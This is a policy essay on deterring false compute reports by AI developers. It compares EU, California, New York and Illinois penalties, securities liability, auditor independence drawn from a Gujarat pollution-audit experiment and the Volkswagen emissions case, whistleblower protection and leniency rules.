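The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the highest penalties that now apply to compute reporting. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaking the AI Act's rules, which would cover failing to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP, and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*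 also lists refusing the Commission access to a model. The Commission can fine a developer for negligence, even if the breach wasn't deliberate. The Act also has a lower ceiling of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for misleading information, but in the text quoted by Mishcon de Reya, it applies to answers given to national authorities and product-certification bodies.

The fine is capped at 3 per cent of revenue in the preceding financial year, which can be far below current revenue at a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was reportedly $4.5 billion, so a fine based on that year could not exceed $135 million. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and 3 per cent of that is almost $1 billion.

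The American state penalties are far smaller. The table shows the largest gain that each maximum penalty would offset at a 20 per cent chance of detection.

| Law | Violation | Maximum penalty | Largest gain cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, turnover of $4.5 billion | Missing notification or misleading information | $135 million | $27 million |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $40 billion | The same | $1.2 billion | $240 million |
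| California SB 53 | Missing document, or false statement about catastrophic risk or the safety framework | $1 million per violation | $200,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | The same | $1 million | $200,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | The same | $3 million | $600,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, company disclosure statement | False information left uncorrected for a year | $365,000 | $73,000 |

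The state laws also cover few false statements about compute. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers only materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework, and it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A false compute share in a blog post might therefore not violate SB 53. If the company had promised in its framework to publish accurate shares, as Dean and Larsen suggest as a first step, the same figure could be a false statement about compliance. But even ten violations would cost at most $10 million, a twentieth of the gain in the example.

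Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer's disclosure statement covers its owners, addresses and contacts. The office that administers the law may add reporting requirements, which might include compute.

Legislators in both states originally proposed higher penalties. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's penalties fell from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. Even the original amounts would not have deterred a leading developer, because at a 20 per cent chance of detection, a $30 million penalty offsets a gain of only $6 million.

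### Why a securities filing carries more liability

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties in California, and New York's law gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. By contrast, investors can sue over financial filings themselves.

A false blog post can also be illegal. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and investors can sue a company that misleads them, though investors generally have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares sold under a prospectus such as Anthropic's S-1 can sue the company over a materially false statement without proving intent to deceive. The directors, the executives who signed the prospectus and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they took reasonable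 care to check it.

After a company lists its shares, its chief executive and chief financial officer have to certify its quarterly and annual reports. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. This personal risk can influence a manager who would be willing to let the company pay $1 million.

The potential damages are also much larger. If a company worth $500 billion loses 5 per cent of its value when a falsehood is exposed, its shareholders lose $25 billion. Only some of them could recover anything, but a small fraction of that loss would exceed every state penalty in the table.

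Securities law protects investors, though, and their interests may differ from the public's. Suppose a company reports that 15 per cent of its compute goes to capabilities research when the true share is 30 per cent. Investors might be pleased to learn that it was building its next model faster than it had said. If the share price didn't fall, they would have no loss to claim. A court might also decide that a small error in the safety share wouldn't matter to a reasonable investor. Putting compute figures in financial filings would therefore deter lies about costs more than lies about how compute is split between capabilities and safety, unless a separate law penalised false allocations.

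### Auditors who worked for the plants they checked

The size of the penalty makes little difference if an auditor helps to conceal a false figure. The best experimental evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

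Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed certification, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

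The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and about half of them, chosen at random, had to follow new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, so the plant had no control over the payment.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
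- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules, which showed how unreliable the old system was. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors put 73 per cent of the plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range.

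The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-checks did not. This shows that the auditors were inventing numbers that looked legal without looking suspiciously good. If the plants had only been cleaning up as much as they had to, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some cheating continued, and 39 per cent of the particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks. The improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, because several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules.

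The plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extremely high readings are given less weight. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this with how the regulator treated violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from accurate reports. It warned plants that it would close them, or had their utilities cut off, in more than 70 per cent of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent when it was up to one and a half times the limit.

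The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Two years is also too short to know whether back-checkers would eventually start colluding with auditors.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Volkswagen changed how its cars ran during emissions tests, rather than falsifying the measurements as the people taking them in Gujarat did. From 2009, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

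Road tests uncovered this after the regulators' laboratories had missed it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The team published its results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found that they still exceeded the limit. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

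Volkswagen later paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, and the affair cost it more than €30 billion in all. Penalties that large had always been possible but hadn't deterred the company, presumably because the people involved thought nobody would find out. The refusal to approve new car models seems to have worked faster than the prospect of a fine. The AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power to demand that a developer restrict or withdraw an AI model.

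### What carries over to compute

Back-checking would suit compute reports well. A second auditor could repeat a fifth of the first one's work, and the regulator could base fees on how well the results agree. With five leading developers audited quarterly, that would mean only four repeat audits a year. The cost is manageable, but with so few checks it would take years to tell whether a particular auditor was biased.

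Past compute use is harder to re-measure than boiler smoke. The colleges in Gujarat could take their own samples because a boiler produces much the same smoke ten days later. A second auditor can't observe last month's computing, and has to work from the logs, bills and saved models that the operator has kept. Back-checks would therefore need a strict rule on keeping records, and they would miss anything neither auditor could see.

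If several developers reported totals just under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, they might have trained smaller models to avoid the rules, which is legal, or they might have understated their totals. Repeat audits of those reports, as in the Gujarat method, could show which they had done.

Assigning auditors at random is harder in AI than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations could audit a frontier developer's job log. A developer also has good reason to refuse an unfamiliar auditor access to its research. A regulator could approve a short list of auditors with suitable security and choose from it at random. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for such complex work.

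Volkswagen's deception shows the danger of predictable checks. A company that knows which week an auditor will examine can postpone its capabilities work until the following week. Unannounced dates help, as does evidence that the operator doesn't produce itself, such as a cloud company's bill. The road test provided similar outside evidence about Volkswagen, but it used a car that anyone could buy. An independent researcher can't enter a developer's data centre, so outsiders are much less likely to expose a false compute report without help from a regulator or an employee.

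### Who hires the AI auditors?

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that annual audits begin in 2028 and that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the reports. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

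The developer still hires the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, says the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, which can't depend on the results. These rules prevent crude bribery, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's old system had similar safeguards.

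California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment". In Illinois, the firm says, an auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's law. That audit would probably cover compute figures only if the developer had made promises about them in its safety framework.

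The other arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic has also promised to let outside experts work inside the company as embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same.

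| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who can end the relationship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, within rules on competence and independence | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, by hiring someone else the next year |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | The company, since the accord isn't enforceable |
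| Embedded evaluators | The company, by invitation | Depends on the agreement | The company, by withdrawing its promise |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Nobody at the plant |

An embedded evaluator may see more than an annual auditor. A well-known evaluator that resigned in protest would also embarrass its host. Reputation can keep auditors honest in a small market where everyone knows them. Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough, because recent American experience suggests that even a market with very few firms can produce unreliable reports without oversight.

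Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers share the cost of the state office that administers the law. A state could fund more independent audits in the same way, by collecting fees from developers and choosing the auditors itself. Developers would still pay for the audits but couldn't withhold payment from an auditor they disliked.

### Staff who speak up

Employees can raise the chance of detection without any new technology. If 50 people know about a false report and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 39 per cent. Combining this with an audit that has a 20 per cent chance of detection brings the total chance to about 52 per cent, and the penalty needed to cancel a $200 million gain falls from $1 billion to about $390 million. If only ten people know, the chance that at least one reports it drops to about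 10 per cent.

California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and inform directors every quarter. This channel is in the text of SB 53, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as an improvement Illinois made on California's law. The firm says New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

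California's whistleblower protection is poorly suited to compute reporting because it covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs or an accountant who pays for outside chips may not qualify, though the state's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, and contractors may be the people who know about research on outside chips.

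An employee who discovers a false compute share may also have little legal protection if no law requires the figure to be accurate, because there would be no violation to report. Putting the figures in the safety framework would help with this too, since a false statement about compliance with the framework would itself break the law.

SB 53 offers informants no reward. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Under a similar scheme, an informant in a case with a $1 billion compute penalty would receive at least $100 million, enough to compensate them for losing their career. The scheme would also attract weak claims, which the regulator would need staff to sort through.

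### Signatures and corrections

Requiring a chief executive's signature can make the executive look for mislabelled jobs, though the signature itself can't reveal them. The certificate should therefore cover the company's controls as well as its totals. It might state who can change a job's label, how the company checks those changes and what the last internal review found. Sarbanes-Oxley requires something similar for financial reports. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an executive to sign, and both penalize the company.

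Honest companies will also discover mistakes after filing, and will have to choose between correcting them and hoping that nobody notices. If the full penalty is $1 billion and the chance of detection is 20 per cent, silence has an expected cost of $200 million. The company will do better by correcting the mistake if that costs less than $200 million.

Leniency needs limits, or a company could lie, keep the benefit and confess just before an audit. A company should lose any gain from an error, and it should qualify for a lower penalty only if it reports the error before an investigator asks about it. Under New York's daily penalty, a developer that leaves false information in its disclosure statement risks $10,000 after ten days and $365,000 after a year. These amounts are trivial for a large company, but the growing penalty gives it a reason to correct the statement quickly.

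### When heavy penalties produce silence

Critics of large fines argue that the fines could make companies disclose less. A company that voluntarily publishes a compute figure risks a fine that a silent competitor avoids. Suppose its lawyers see a 5 per cent chance that an honest estimate will prove wrong enough for a $1 billion fine. Publishing then has an expected cost of $50 million, so the lawyers would advise the company to publish nothing, or to publish a statement too vague to be false.

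This objection is strong against punishing errors in voluntary disclosures, which include nearly all the allocation figures published so far. Anthropic might not have released its July breakdown if it could have been punished for errors in it. The objection is weaker when reporting is compulsory and a missing report carries the same penalty as a false one. SB 53 and Article 101 both set the same maximum penalty for missing and false information, but SB 53 doesn't require a compute figure.

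A stated margin of error also protects honest companies. The European guidelines already allow estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 per cent. Beyond that margin, the penalty could rise with the size of the understatement and with evidence of intent. With a flat penalty, a company that had decided to lie would have no reason to keep the understatement small.

A regulator also has to use its penalties. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity. Around 30 per cent of the plants in the experiment still submitted nothing each year, some because they were no longer eligible and others because they took the risk. The dirtiest plants under the old rules seem to have been especially likely not to submit. A compute regulator that checked only the reports it received could miss the developers with the most to hide.
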